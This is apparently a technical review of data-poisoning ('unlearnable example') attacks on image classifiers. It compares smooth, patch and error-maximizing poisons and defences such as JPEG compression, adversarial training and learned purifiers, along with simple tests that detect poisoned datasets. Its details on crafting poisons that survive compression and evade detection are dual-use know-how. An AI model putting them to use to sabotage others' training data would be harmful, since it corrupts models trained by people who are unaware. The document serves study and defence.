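The smooth patterns do 55% to 79% as much damage as pixel noise when measured by final accuracy. But by peak accuracy, the patterns with 2 × 2 to 7 × 7 coefficients do 1.5 to 1.8 times as much damage as pixel noise. They also do more damage than the 250-step error-maximizing poison, which has a peak accuracy of 57.30%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend judging poisons by peak accuracy, but they conclude that low-frequency perturbations fail to achieve low test accuracy.

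The differences between neighbouring sizes mean little, because the table has only one result per size and another random draw might change the order. Final accuracy also moves up and down without a trend. The jump in peak accuracy at 8 × 8 is larger, and the authors observed that victims tend to learn the patterns more slowly as the number of frequencies grows.

One possible explanation for the high final accuracies is that smooth patterns are easy to learn but hard to tell apart from ordinary shading. Suppose the DCT coefficients of clean images vary independently with variances $\sigma_j^2$. How reliably the best linear test can tell whether an image contains a known pattern with coefficients $V_j$ then depends on

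$$\sum_j\frac{V_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Natural images vary most at low frequencies, as the spectra in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* confirm, so a smooth pattern adds less to this sum than fine noise with the same energy. The victim model may therefore learn the smooth pattern early but still rely partly on the real content, because the pattern alone doesn't always predict the label. Nobody has tested this explanation on these poisons.

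A simpler explanation is that the smooth patterns had less energy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limit them to 8/255, like their other additive poisons, but don't describe how they scaled the Gaussian patterns to that limit or report their energy. The pixel noise probably changes every value by the full 8 levels. A smooth pattern that peaks at 8 levels changes most values by much less, so the comparison may not separate the effect of low frequency from that of low energy.

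### Coloured patches

The same study includes patterns that are coarse but not smooth. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divided each image into patches and gave each patch a random colour shift, which raises or lowers each of the three colour values by the full budget. All images of a class share the same pattern of shifts.

| Patches per image | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
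| 1 | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 2 | 34.96 | 31.14 |
| 4 | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 | 24.54 | 20.32 |
| 64 | 33.21 | 13.00 |
| 128 | 44.26 | 12.22 |
| 1,024 (one per pixel) | 66.58 | 11.64 |

The last row is the pixel noise from the previous table. Four patches lower final accuracy as much as 1,024 do, and they lower peak accuracy by 42 points more. Their peak of 24.51% is the lowest of any poison in the study, including the error-maximizing ones.

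The single patch is a uniform tint. It is weak because its three colour values can each only go up or down, which gives eight possible tints for ten classes. Ten random draws produce about six distinct tints on average, and classes that share a tint cannot be distinguished by colour. Four patches give 4,096 possible patterns, so a repeat is unlikely. Wang and colleagues' colour shift, which lowered accuracy to 20.70%, used a search to choose the tint for each class and had much looser limits.

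The four-patch result also suggests that low frequency alone doesn't make a poison weak. On average, about 82% of a random four-patch pattern's energy lies in the four lowest coefficients for each colour, which the 2 × 2 smooth poison also uses. Yet final accuracy is 11.45% with the patches and 45.36% with the smooth patterns. Unlike the smooth patterns, the patches have sharp edges and use the full budget everywhere, and either difference could explain the gap. Testing smooth patterns with the same root-mean-square change as the patches would separate the two explanations, although their peaks would have to exceed 8 levels.

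Region poisons, which are made of patches, also remained learnable when Zhu and colleagues added perturbations of 32/255, four times the poison's own budget. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues admit that the patches are slightly perceptible, and such regular patterns may also be easy to detect with a statistical test.

### Could an error-maximizing poison be smooth?

The requirements for a random class-wise pattern are easier to meet than those for an error-maximizing perturbation. The pattern only has to differ from those of the other classes, and it is identical in every image of its class. An error-maximizing perturbation differs from image to image and has to contain features of a wrong class. If those features are mostly fine detail, removing the high frequencies would remove the poison. None of the studies discussed here confines an error-maximizing poison to low frequencies, so the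 figures of 29% to 49% don't show how well such a poison would work.

Image size probably matters. On CIFAR-10, an 8 × 8 corner reaches at most four cycles across the picture, which is enough for blotches of colour but not for whiskers or fur. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, an eighth of the frequencies in each direction still gives the poisoner 2,352 numbers to choose, compared with 3,072 in a whole CIFAR-10 picture. Guo and colleagues could fool an ImageNet classifier every time within that limit, though the typical change was about 1.6 times as large as without it. If poisoning followed the same ratio, confining a poison at 8/255 would resemble lowering its budget to about 5/255. On ImageNet, the class-targeted poison lost only 3% of its damage when Fowl and colleagues lowered the budget to 4/255, so the limit might weaken it only slightly. This is a rough guess, because the recolouring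 poisons showed that success in fooling a network can be a poor guide to damage in training.

Fowl and colleagues' poisons from an adversarially trained crafting model were nearly harmless, leaving victim models with between 77.70% and 85.58% accuracy across five architectures. This result might seem to be better evidence about smooth poisons. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training on ImageNet removes a network's weaknesses mainly outside the low frequencies. If so, an attack on such a network would have to rely on coarser changes, and the failure of the resulting poison would suggest that smooth poisons in general may be weak.

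That inference is weak for CIFAR-10, the dataset Fowl and colleagues used. Sharma and colleagues found that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool with low-frequency perturbations than with unrestricted ones, so its remaining weaknesses were not confined to low frequencies. Even the unrestricted attack, with ten steps at 8/255, succeeded on only 54.6% of images. A poison crafted on such a network may be harmless because many of its images carry weak wrong-class features, whatever their frequency. Fowl and colleagues attribute the result to the different features that robust networks use and do not mention smoothness. Neither group measured the spectrum of a poison crafted on a robust model.

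A direct test would be to craft class-targeted poisons on one ordinary ResNet-18, keeping 4, 8, 16 or all 32 frequencies in each direction. The poisons would need the same norm budget and the same root-mean-square change, so that differences in energy couldn't explain the results, as they might for the random patterns.

### NTGA and DeepConfuse

A crafting method that favours broad patterns might also produce smooth perturbations without a frequency limit. DeepConfuse and NTGA work very differently from PGD on a trained network. Both try to solve the nested problem that error-maximizing poisons avoid, which is to maximize the victim's loss on clean images after it has trained on the poison.

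In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) introduced DeepConfuse, which trains a second network to generate the perturbations. In each of 500 rounds, they trained a fresh classifier on images with the generator's current noise and recorded its training steps. They then went back through those steps, calculated how the noise would have moved the classifier at each one, and adjusted the generator so that the updated classifier would do worse on clean images. The generator's last layer squeezes its output between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by the budget, so the noise always stays within the limit. At a budget of 0.032, about 8/255, a small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. Fowl and colleagues list 31.10% for a ResNet-18 and say the method takes five to seven days on a graphics processor for simple datasets.

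Feng and colleagues do not describe the noise as smooth, and their generator's design doesn't guarantee that it is. For CIFAR-10 they used a U-Net, a network whose direct connections carry fine detail from early layers to late ones.

In NTGA, from Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, a formula takes the place of the victim. The average prediction of a family of infinitely wide networks after training for time $t$ is

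$$\bar f(X^m)=K^{m,n}(K^{n,n})^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K^{n,n}t}\big)Y^n$$

The matrix $K^{n,n}$ holds similarity scores between the poisoned training images, and $K^{m,n}$ holds scores between clean validation images and the training images. $Y^n$ contains the labels and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The poisoner can differentiate this expression with respect to the perturbations without running any training, and takes ten signed-gradient steps to raise the validation loss. In Yuan and Wu's own test with a small convolutional network, the best setting of $t$ lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.12% to 40.52%, while DeepConfuse lowered it to 44.84%.

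Yuan and Wu use "smoother" to describe how the loss changes as the training data changes. A perturbation found on a smooth loss surface can still look like speckle.

Other evidence on whether NTGA's perturbations are smooth is mixed. At the same PSNR, NTGA had a higher SSIM than Liu and colleagues' own poison, which fits a smoother pattern, but noise concentrated on textured areas would also raise SSIM. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports that unlearnable perturbations are weak in low frequencies and relatively strong in middle and high ones. Accuracy under NTGA rose from 11.83% to 67.12% when the victim froze the early layers of a pretrained network, and the paper's explanation is that those layers filter such perturbations out. If that is right, NTGA probably does not consist mainly of low frequencies.

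Even a clear answer for NTGA or DeepConfuse would be weak evidence about poisons from Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing attack. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) lists NTGA and the error-maximizing attack as separate methods, and their perturbations may have different frequency spectra.

### Why smooth changes can be easy to see

People are most sensitive to differences in brightness at medium spatial frequencies, around two to five cycles per degree, and less sensitive to finer and broader patterns. Whether a DCT pattern is low-frequency for a viewer therefore depends on the size of the image on the screen. A CIFAR-10 picture shown at its native size on an ordinary monitor, half a metre away, is about one degree wide. The finest wave in an 8 × 8 corner completes 3.5 cycles across the picture, so it falls in the most visible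 range. Single-pixel speckle in the same picture reaches about 16 cycles per degree and is harder to see.

The usual budget of 8 levels is large compared with what people can detect. On a mid-grey surface, a wave that rises and falls by 8 levels has a contrast of about 14% on a typical display. Under good conditions and on a blank background, people can detect a contrast of about 1% at the frequencies they see best. A busy photograph hides much more than a blank background, but a clear sky or a studio backdrop is nearly blank.

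Smooth poisons can also be visible as colour. People are less sensitive to brightness differences when a pattern is broad, but they remain sensitive to colour differences. The random smooth poisons draw separate numbers for red, green and blue, so the three waves rise and fall in different places and leave tinted blotches. A viewer without the original might take an even tint for warm lighting, but a grey wall that drifts from pink to green is harder to explain. Using the same wave for all three colours would avoid the blotches and let the pattern survive conversion to grayscale, but the poisoner would have only a third as many numbers to choose.

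Sharma and colleagues inspected example images themselves and judged low-frequency perturbations, limited to at most 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, to be perceptible at a budget of 16/255. They judged unrestricted perturbations of the same strength imperceptible. That budget is twice the usual one for poisons. Guo and colleagues call their low-frequency perturbations imperceptible, but these typically changed pixel values by only two or three levels.

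A smooth poison also usually can't be confined to textured areas, where changes are hardest to see. Perceptual limits work largely by moving changes out of areas like sky and into gravel, foliage or hair. A perturbation made from an 8 × 8 corner of low frequencies can't follow the boundaries between these areas, because on a photograph 224 pixels wide its narrowest light or dark band is 32 pixels across. A band strong enough to matter in the foliage will usually spill into the sky beside it.

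## Do hidden poisons survive compression and filtering?

An error-maximizing poison at the usual budget of 8/255 survives light JPEG compression but not heavy compression. Two groups of researchers tried the same compression-based defence on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and both times the victim's accuracy rose from 7% or 8% to about 84%. Training on clean images gives about 94%, and the compression itself causes most of the remaining gap. Blurring the images or adding random noise barely improved the victim's accuracy.

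### What JPEG and grayscale conversion discard

JPEG starts by turning each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. The brightness is

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

Most encoders then store the colour values at half the resolution, because people see fine detail mainly in brightness. The encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the DCT to write each block as 64 coefficients. It then rounds every coefficient $V$ to a multiple of a step $Q$:

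$$V\;\to\;Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(V/Q)$$

A table gives the rounding step for each of the 64 coefficients, and the quality setting scales all the steps up or down. High frequencies get the largest steps because they contribute less to what people see, as Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shield*, a study of JPEG as a defence against test-time attacks.

JPEG compression erases a faint pattern on a plain background if the pattern's coefficient is smaller than half a quantization step. The table below applies this rule to three brightness patterns that each peak at the full budget of 8 levels. It uses the example quantization table from the JPEG standard, scaled in the usual way.

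| Pattern within a block | Its coefficient | Step at quality 90 | Step at quality 50 | Step at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even shade | 64 | 3 | 16 | 80 |
| Half a wave across the block | 45 | 2 | 11 | 55 |
| Finest pattern in both directions | 32 | 20 | 99 | 255 |

The even shade and the half wave survive at all three settings, but the finest pattern survives only at quality 90.

A real error-maximizing poison spreads its budget over many waves. *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) reports that its average ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 is 1.45, which is a root-mean-square change of 6.7 levels. The DCT preserves energy, so a typical coefficient is no larger than about 7. At JPEG quality 10, even the smallest brightness step is 50, so rounding would usually erase a coefficient of 7 whatever its frequency. At quality 90, the steps run from 2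 to 24, and much of the poison should survive.

Grayscale conversion keeps only the brightness, $Y$, so it removes differences between the colours but does not filter by frequency. If a poison raises red and blue by 8 levels and lowers green by 8, the brightness changes by only 1.4 levels, whereas a poison that raises all three by 8 keeps its full 8-level change.

### Image Shortcut Squeezing

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested simple compression against the perturbations (the "shortcuts") in 12 kinds of unlearnable examples. Compression restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average.

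JPEG compression removed most of the effect of the class-targeted error-maximizing poison, while grayscale conversion barely helped. The victim had 8.17% accuracy with no defence, 9.11% after grayscale conversion and 83.87% after JPEG compression at quality 10. Clean training images compressed the same way give 85.38%, so the poison then lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points. (Another table in the paper gives 88.65% for clean images with JPEG, which would put the remaining loss closer to five points.) The paper also lists 83.77% for the poison with JPEG on CIFAR-100, which must be a misprint, since networks of this kind reach only about 75% there with clean data.

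Liu, Zhao and Larson found that JPEG works best against high-frequency poisons and grayscale conversion against low-frequency ones. They trace the difference in frequency to how much the crafting model has been trained. A fully trained network, such as the one used to make the error-maximizing poison, produces fine perturbations, whereas a network early in training produces coarse ones. Error-minimizing poisons are coarse because the poisoner computes them while the crafting model is still learning. Grayscale conversion counters the low-frequency poisons only because their colours differ.

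Zhu and colleagues tested the defence independently and found that it raised the accuracy of a victim trained on the error-maximizing poison from 7.19% to 84.36%. Most other defences they tried were much weaker against this poison. Their own method, which combines strong random augmentation with adversarial noise from a small network, reached 61.19%, although it restored a victim of the error-minimizing poison to 88.01%. UEraser, an earlier defence based on augmentation, reached 47.46%. The error-maximizing poison is therefore fairly resistant to random transformations during training, which makes its weakness to JPEG more notable.

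The JPEG result applies to a scraper who deliberately compresses the images hard. At quality 90, Liu, Zhao and Larson still measured only 11.97% accuracy, so the poison had lost almost none of its strength. Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *MetaCloak-JPEG* that the large social media platforms compress uploads at qualities between 50 and 95. A photograph may therefore still be poisonous after light compression on upload and become harmless once a scraper recompresses it. The scraper can do this without knowing anything about the poison, but loses about nine points of clean accuracy.

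### Blur, noise and adversarial training

Fowl and colleagues had concluded two years earlier that only adversarial training defended effectively against their poison, but they did not test JPEG compression. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison with each defence they tried.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.25 |
| Random noise, same budget as the poison | 6.55 |
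| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 8.11 |
| CutMix (pasting in part of another image) | 10.09 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94 |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 15.86 |
| DP-SGD (clipping the training gradients and adding noise) | 24.61 |
| Adversarial training | 83.01 |

Random noise fails because, unlike the class-targeted poison, it has no relation to the label and so averages out over 5,000 dog images.

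Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small perturbations, and each clean photograph lies within 8/255 of its poisoned copy. A network that correctly classifies every image within 8/255 of the poisoned copy therefore classifies the clean photograph correctly too. No network does this perfectly in practice, but an accuracy of 83.01% is close to the method's limit, since the adversarially trained network that Laidlaw and colleagues tested reached only 86.8% with clean CIFAR-10 images.

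Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose clean ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.13% to 47.91%, even with no poison in the data. Adversarial training also takes much more computation than standard training, because every step includes an attack. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression gives the victim the same accuracy as adversarial training with almost no extra computation.

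### Why rounding may succeed where blurring fails

Blur and JPEG both remove fine detail, so it is odd that one left the victim with 12% accuracy and the other with 84%. No study has isolated the reason. The simplest possibility is that the blur was too weak. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma=1$ leaves under 1% of the finest wave, which repeats every two pixels, and about 73% of a wave that repeats every eight pixels. Fowl and colleagues don't state the width they used. Liu, Zhao and Larson also tested Gaussian blur, but with $\sigma=0.1$, which leaves 95% of even the finest wave, so their test provides almost no evidence about the effect of blurring.

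A second possibility would apply even to a strong blur. Blurring shrinks the poison and the photograph by the same factor at each frequency, so the poison stays equally strong relative to the detail around it, and the victim network can learn to amplify whatever is left. Rounding, by contrast, keeps the photograph's strong edges to within half a step but sets most of the faint coefficients to zero, and a poison with a small norm budget consists almost entirely of faint coefficients.

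*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) gives some support for this, though it concerns poisons against image generators. It found that most pixel changes lay near the positive or negative limit of the budget before JPEG compression, and formed a bell curve centred near zero afterwards.

Rounding doesn't remove all of the poison, however. In a busy photograph, the image's own coefficients can lie anywhere between two multiples of the step, so a small change sometimes alters which multiple a coefficient rounds to. Averaged over thousands of images, these shifts preserve part of the poison's signal. But at quality 10, rounding also adds errors of about 15 levels or more wherever the photograph has large coefficients, far more than the random noise that Fowl and colleagues added. JPEG's success may therefore be partly due to the size of these errors.

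Kim and Sandoval-Segura add a reason for caution about explanations based on frequency. JPEG rounds each small block separately, with different steps for brightness and colour, so it's hard to tell from the victim's accuracy which frequencies carried the poison. They instead tested a plain DCT filter, which keeps only the lowest frequencies of the whole image, on CUDA, a poison that blurs every image in a class with the same random filter.

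| Processing of the CUDA images | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet, 100 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25 | 17.33 | 2.68 |
| DCT filter | 37.48 | 21.06 | 40.84 |
| Random sharpening | 29.01 | 27.27 | 6.34 |
| Random sharpening and DCT filter | 78.53 | 53.33 | 43.08 |
| Clean images, no processing | 94.34 | 74.41 | 81.76 |

On the CIFAR datasets, the DCT filter does little on its own. If the poison blurs every dog image one way and every cat image another, applying the same fixed filter to all of them still leaves the two classes with different blurs. Random sharpening varies from image to image, which breaks the link between blur and label, but the victim model needs both the sharpening and the DCT filter to recover most of its accuracy.

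On ImageNet, the DCT filter alone provides nearly all the benefit, but at the best setting it keeps only an 11 × 11 corner of coefficients for a photograph 224 pixels wide. Kim and Sandoval-Segura don't report how the same processing affects a victim trained on clean images, so the 39-point gap to the last row could come from remaining poison or lost detail. They also don't test the filter on an error-maximizing poison, which would be the most direct way to find out whether blurring failed because it was too mild.

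### Does moving the poison to low frequencies rescue it?

In theory, a smooth pattern that uses its full budget can survive JPEG compression even at quality 10, as the half wave in the first table does. The smooth patterns that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built from the lowest DCT coefficients complete less than one cycle in each JPEG block, so they fall at the frequencies where the quantization steps are smallest.

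The best evidence that availability poisons can survive compression comes from coarse patches. Zhu and colleagues tested a poison that adds 16 coloured patches to each image. With the compression defence, the victim model reached 67.11% accuracy, the lowest for any of the eight poisons tested and 17 points lower than for the error-maximizing poison. If the patches form a regular grid, each covers exactly one 8 × 8 JPEG block, so its brightness shift is uniform across the block and survives rounding well. Other defences still work against the patches. Accuracy was 85.78% with adversarial training and 93.51% with Zhu and colleagues' own method.

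Backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger for later use, show the same tendency. *Checkerboard* (2026) found that strong JPEG compression and DCT filtering can suppress a trigger that alternates from pixel to pixel. A coarser checkerboard kept working under milder compression and resisted the DCT filter much better. A trigger is easier to make coarse than an error-maximizing perturbation because it only has to be recognizable, not resemble another class.

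Fardin and colleagues measured how much of each DCT coefficient's magnitude remains after compression at quality 50. They found that 80% to 90% remains in the low-frequency corner and only 15% to 20% in the highest-frequency corner. The exact percentages are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives at least 95% for low frequencies and 56.5% for high frequencies as a whole. They may also overstate how well a low-frequency poison survives. A photograph's low-frequency coefficients are large, so rounding removes only a small fraction of each one, but it can still erase a faint change at the same frequency.

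Fardin and colleagues wanted to protect faces from DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator to depict a particular person from four to eight photographs. They included JPEG compression in the crafting process so that the optimizer could find perturbations that survive it. Ordinary gradient methods can't optimize through JPEG because its rounding step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore rounded normally when computing the compressed image, but computed gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged. They started with gentle compression and gradually extended the range down to quality 50.

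The paper reports that 91.3% of the perturbation survives JPEG, up from about 35% at the start. The survival score is

$$\sqrt{\cos(\delta_{\text{before}},\delta_{\text{after}})\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\lVert\delta_{\text{after}}\rVert}{\lVert\delta_{\text{before}}\rVert}\Big)}$$

The cosine measures whether the perturbation keeps its direction, and the second factor measures whether it keeps its size. The square root raises the score, but the increase is still large without it, from about 12% to 83%.

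But the evidence that the surviving perturbation protects anyone is weak. Fardin and colleagues tested four photographs and did not generate any pictures with a fine-tuned model. They measured the generator's denoising loss, which is its error in removing noise from an image, and took a higher loss as a sign of protection. Without compression, the protected images had a loss 0.36 higher than the unprotected ones. At quality 50 the difference was 0.10, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.14 for the two sets of images. By this measure, nearly three quarters of the effect disappeared, even though they had designed the perturbation to survive that level of compression.

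An error-maximizing poisoner could include JPEG in PGD in the same way. Liu, Zhao and Larson tested poisons adapted to their defence and concluded that these did not counter it well. The poisoner must choose a pattern without knowing which filter the scraper will use. Coarse patterns can survive JPEG, and patterns that are equal across the colour channels can survive grayscale conversion. A pattern with both properties leaves the poisoner fewer ways to draw features of a wrong class, and it must still survive adversarial training.

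### Learned purifiers

A scraper who finds heavy JPEG compression too destructive can train a network to clean the images instead. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The training loss penalizes both errors in the rebuilt image and the amount of information in the code. When that information is tightly limited, the code can't hold everything in the image, and the poison tends to be lost.

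Their explanation starts from what makes a poison effective. Consider a feature whose average is $+\delta$ in one class and $-\delta$ in another, with a spread of $\sigma$ within each class, and let $r=\delta/\sigma$. A poison works well when $r$ is large, because the feature then predicts the label reliably. The information penalty measures how far the code departs from a standard bell curve, and for this feature, after rescaling, it satisfies

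$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$$

The penalty grows with $r$. It can reach 1.63 for a feature with $r=5$, but is at most 0.11 for one with $r=0.5$. The regularity that makes a poison easy for the victim to learn therefore also increases the autoencoder's penalty for keeping it. The model is idealized, with two classes and independent features, but the experiments are consistent with it. When Yu and colleagues compared autoencoders and JPEG at the same PSNR, victims trained on the autoencoder's images were more accurate. None of the three poisons in that comparison was error-maximizing.

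The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that learns to predict the perturbation using the class label. The scraper subtracts the predicted perturbation from each image, retrains the system on the result, subtracts again and keeps the rebuilt images. Yu and colleagues report 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75% on 100 classes of ImageNet, compared with 84% and 64% for the best earlier defences. They also report that accuracy on ImageNet is only 4% lower than with clean training data. The scraper needs no clean images but must train two autoencoders before the classifier.

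*BridgePure* (2024) exploits the protection tool itself. If the tool is open to the public, a scraper can submit some clean photographs and collect the protected copies. These pairs are enough to train a generative model that removes the protection from other people's photographs. The social media company that Fowl and colleagues imagine would be vulnerable to this attack, because anyone with an account could upload a picture and download the poisoned version. The scraper's main work is finding clean images of the same kind and training the generative model.

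### Are smaller budgets easier to erase?

Poisons with smaller budgets are probably easier to remove by compression or filtering, but there seems to be no published comparison of error-maximizing poisons at several budgets under the same filter. The argument for JPEG rests on its quantization steps, which are proportional to $100-q$ for quality $q$ between 50 and 100. Going from quality 90 to 80 doubles the steps, which changes the ratio of poison to step as much as halving the poison's budget does. A poison at 4/255 should therefore fare about as well at quality 90 as one at 8/255 does at quality 80, and a poison at 2/255 should fare about as well at quality 90 as one at 8/255 does at quality 60. The comparison is rough because the photograph's own coefficients don't shrink with the budget.

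Adversarial training should also sacrifice less clean accuracy when the poison's budget is smaller. Zhu and colleagues trained against an error-minimizing poison at 8/255. Accuracy was 10.13% with a defence budget of 2/255, 18.64% with 3/255 and 69.92% with 4/255. It peaked at 76.53% with 6/255 and fell to 61.70% with 16/255, because resisting larger perturbations reduces clean accuracy. The defence began to work at about half the poison's budget. If error-maximizing poisons behave the same way, a victim could counter one at 2/255 by training against perturbations of only about 1/255, and would lose less clean accuracy.

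These estimates matter most for Self-Ensemble Protection, which is still strong at 2/255 but might be weaker after an ordinary upload compresses the image to quality 60 to 90. Anyone who posts protected photographs would have to check the copies the platform serves, since scrapers will collect those.

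## Can a simple test tell a poisoned dataset from a clean one?

A simple test can usually tell a poisoned dataset from a clean one at the standard budget of 8/255. Zhu and colleagues ran two kinds of test, each in two versions, on an error-maximizing poison. Three of the four versions flagged the poison on all three datasets, while the fourth, a linear classifier, flagged it only on CIFAR-10. They did not vary the poison's budget, so it is unclear whether a smaller budget, which hides the poison better from people, would also hide it from these tests.

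### The trace a poison leaves in a dataset

For each class, a linear classifier has one weight per colour value in the image. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and picks the class with the highest total. It does badly on photographs because a dog, for example, can be almost any colour and stand anywhere in the frame.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022), Yu, Zhang and colleagues separated the perturbations of several poisons from the photographs and gave each perturbation its photograph's label. They then trained linear classifiers and two-layer networks to predict the labels from the perturbations alone. The table gives the accuracy on the training data.

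| Training data | Linear classifier (%) | Two-layer network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| Error-maximizing perturbations, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| Error-maximizing perturbations, class-targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimizing perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NTGA perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Data is linearly separable if a linear classifier can sort it perfectly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that linearly separable perturbations work as shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label during training but not on realistic test images. A network that recognizes cows by the grass behind them is relying on a natural shortcut. To check that separability is enough to make a poison work, the researchers generated random patterns that cluster by class, without attacking any network. These patterns did as much damage as the crafted poisons, and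 making them for ImageNet took seconds instead of dozens of hours.

The perturbations are easy to separate even though those of the same class hardly resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pairs of error-maximizing perturbations, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.0253 within a class and 0.0036 between classes. If every perturbation has length 1, an average similarity of $c$ means that the average perturbation of a class has length

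$$\sqrt{c}=\sqrt{0.0253}\approx 0.16$$

A typical perturbation therefore has a component of about 0.16 along a direction that its whole class shares. For a random pattern of 3,072 values, that component would typically be only $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$. The shared component is faint in each image but easy to find with thousands of images.

A detector doesn't have the perturbations alone, however. It has photographs with perturbations added, and for a list of weights $w$ the total is

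$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta$$

The photograph's term $w\cdot x$ obscures the poison's term $w\cdot\delta$ because photographs vary far more than perturbations do. But photographs vary mostly in coarse patterns, while the error-maximizing poison is largely fine detail, so training can find weights that pick up the poison and filter out most of the photograph.

For one simple poison, Zhu and colleagues proved that the poisoned images themselves are separable. Every image of a class gets the same random pattern, which raises or lowers each value by the full budget $\varepsilon$. The classifier uses the patterns themselves as its weights. For the correct class, all $d$ values of the pattern agree in sign with the weights and add $d\varepsilon^2$ to the total, while the photograph's contributions mostly cancel. With $N$ images and $C$ classes, the probability that the poisoned dataset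 is linearly separable is at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this expression is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, it becomes positive only when each image has about 253,000 colour values, equivalent to a photograph about 290 pixels square. The method works much better than the guarantee suggests, since the classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images right.

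### Two tests with a 70% threshold

Zhu and colleagues' first test measures how well a simple network fits the suspect dataset. The tester trains either a linear classifier or a two-layer network with as many hidden units as the image has colour values, and flags the dataset if accuracy on the training images exceeds 70%. A three-layer network would fit clean data too well for the test to work.

The linear version estimates the linear separability rate of a dataset $S$, which is the highest accuracy that any linear classifier $f$ can reach on it:

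$$\beta_S=\sup_f \mathrm{Acc}(f,S)$$

In the published version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues describe the measured rates for clean datasets as lower bounds, because training may not find the best classifier.

The second test checks whether a network can still learn the labels after a large change in brightness. The tester randomly splits the dataset into training and validation images, then adds 0.5 to every colour value of the training images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other version of the test subtracts 0.5 instead. The tester trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images and measures its accuracy on the unshifted validation images. Again, the tester flags the dataset if the accuracy is above 70%.

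If the dataset is clean, a network trained this way does badly because the unshifted images look so different from the ones it learned from. The small differences that a poison adds between neighbouring pixels are the same before and after the shift, so a network that relies on them still works. Zhu and colleagues note that a shift of 1 would turn every image entirely white or black, which implies that pixel values stop at the ends of the scale. If so, adding 0.5 turns the brighter half of the scale pure white and erases the poison there, but enough survives elsewhere for the network to use.

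The table compares clean data with the error-maximizing poison at 8/255. TinyImageNet is a collection of photographs 64 pixels square, usually in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Linear (%) | Two-layer (%) | Shift of −0.5 (%) | Shift of +0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 46.53 | 57.33 | 49.08 | 42.12 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | 82.48 | 97.52 | 99.96 | 99.20 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 31.71 | 26.52 | 42.15 | 29.02 |
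| CIFAR-100, poisoned | 37.41 | 83.34 | 97.56 | 76.02 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 49.38 | 7.24 | 30.63 | 20.28 |
| TinyImageNet, poisoned | 63.89 | 97.32 | 98.85 | 85.22 |

The linear classifier misses the poison on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but every other score for poisoned data is above 70%. An appendix gives slightly different figures for the first two tests on poisoned CIFAR-10 (80.48% and 98.52%), but the conclusions are the same.

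Even the two poisoned datasets the test misses show evidence of poisoning. The poison raises the linear score by 5.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 14.5 on TinyImageNet. With tens of thousands of images, chance could not explain either difference. But a tester can only use these differences if they know how a clean version of the dataset would score, and someone with a scraped collection doesn't know that. The fixed threshold works without a clean score, but it misses weaker traces.

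The two-layer network's scores on clean data look too low. It can reproduce any linear classifier, so at its best it should score at least as high, yet on clean TinyImageNet it reaches 7.24% against the linear classifier's 49.38%. The likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues trained it on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. They say these common augmentations easily break linear separability, and they use the two-layer network because it still detects poisons despite them.

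### Which poison the tests detected

Zhu and colleagues call the poison Err-max and credit it to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022). That paper introduces a different poison, robust error-minimizing noise, which is meant to keep working when the victim uses adversarial training. Its only error-maximizing poison is a baseline that Fu and colleagues rebuilt from Fowl and colleagues' description. This baseline is the class-targeted version, again with 250 PGD steps on CIFAR-10. The printed formula maximizes the loss for the wrong label, which would push images away from the target class. This is probably a mistake, because the text describes a targeted attack.

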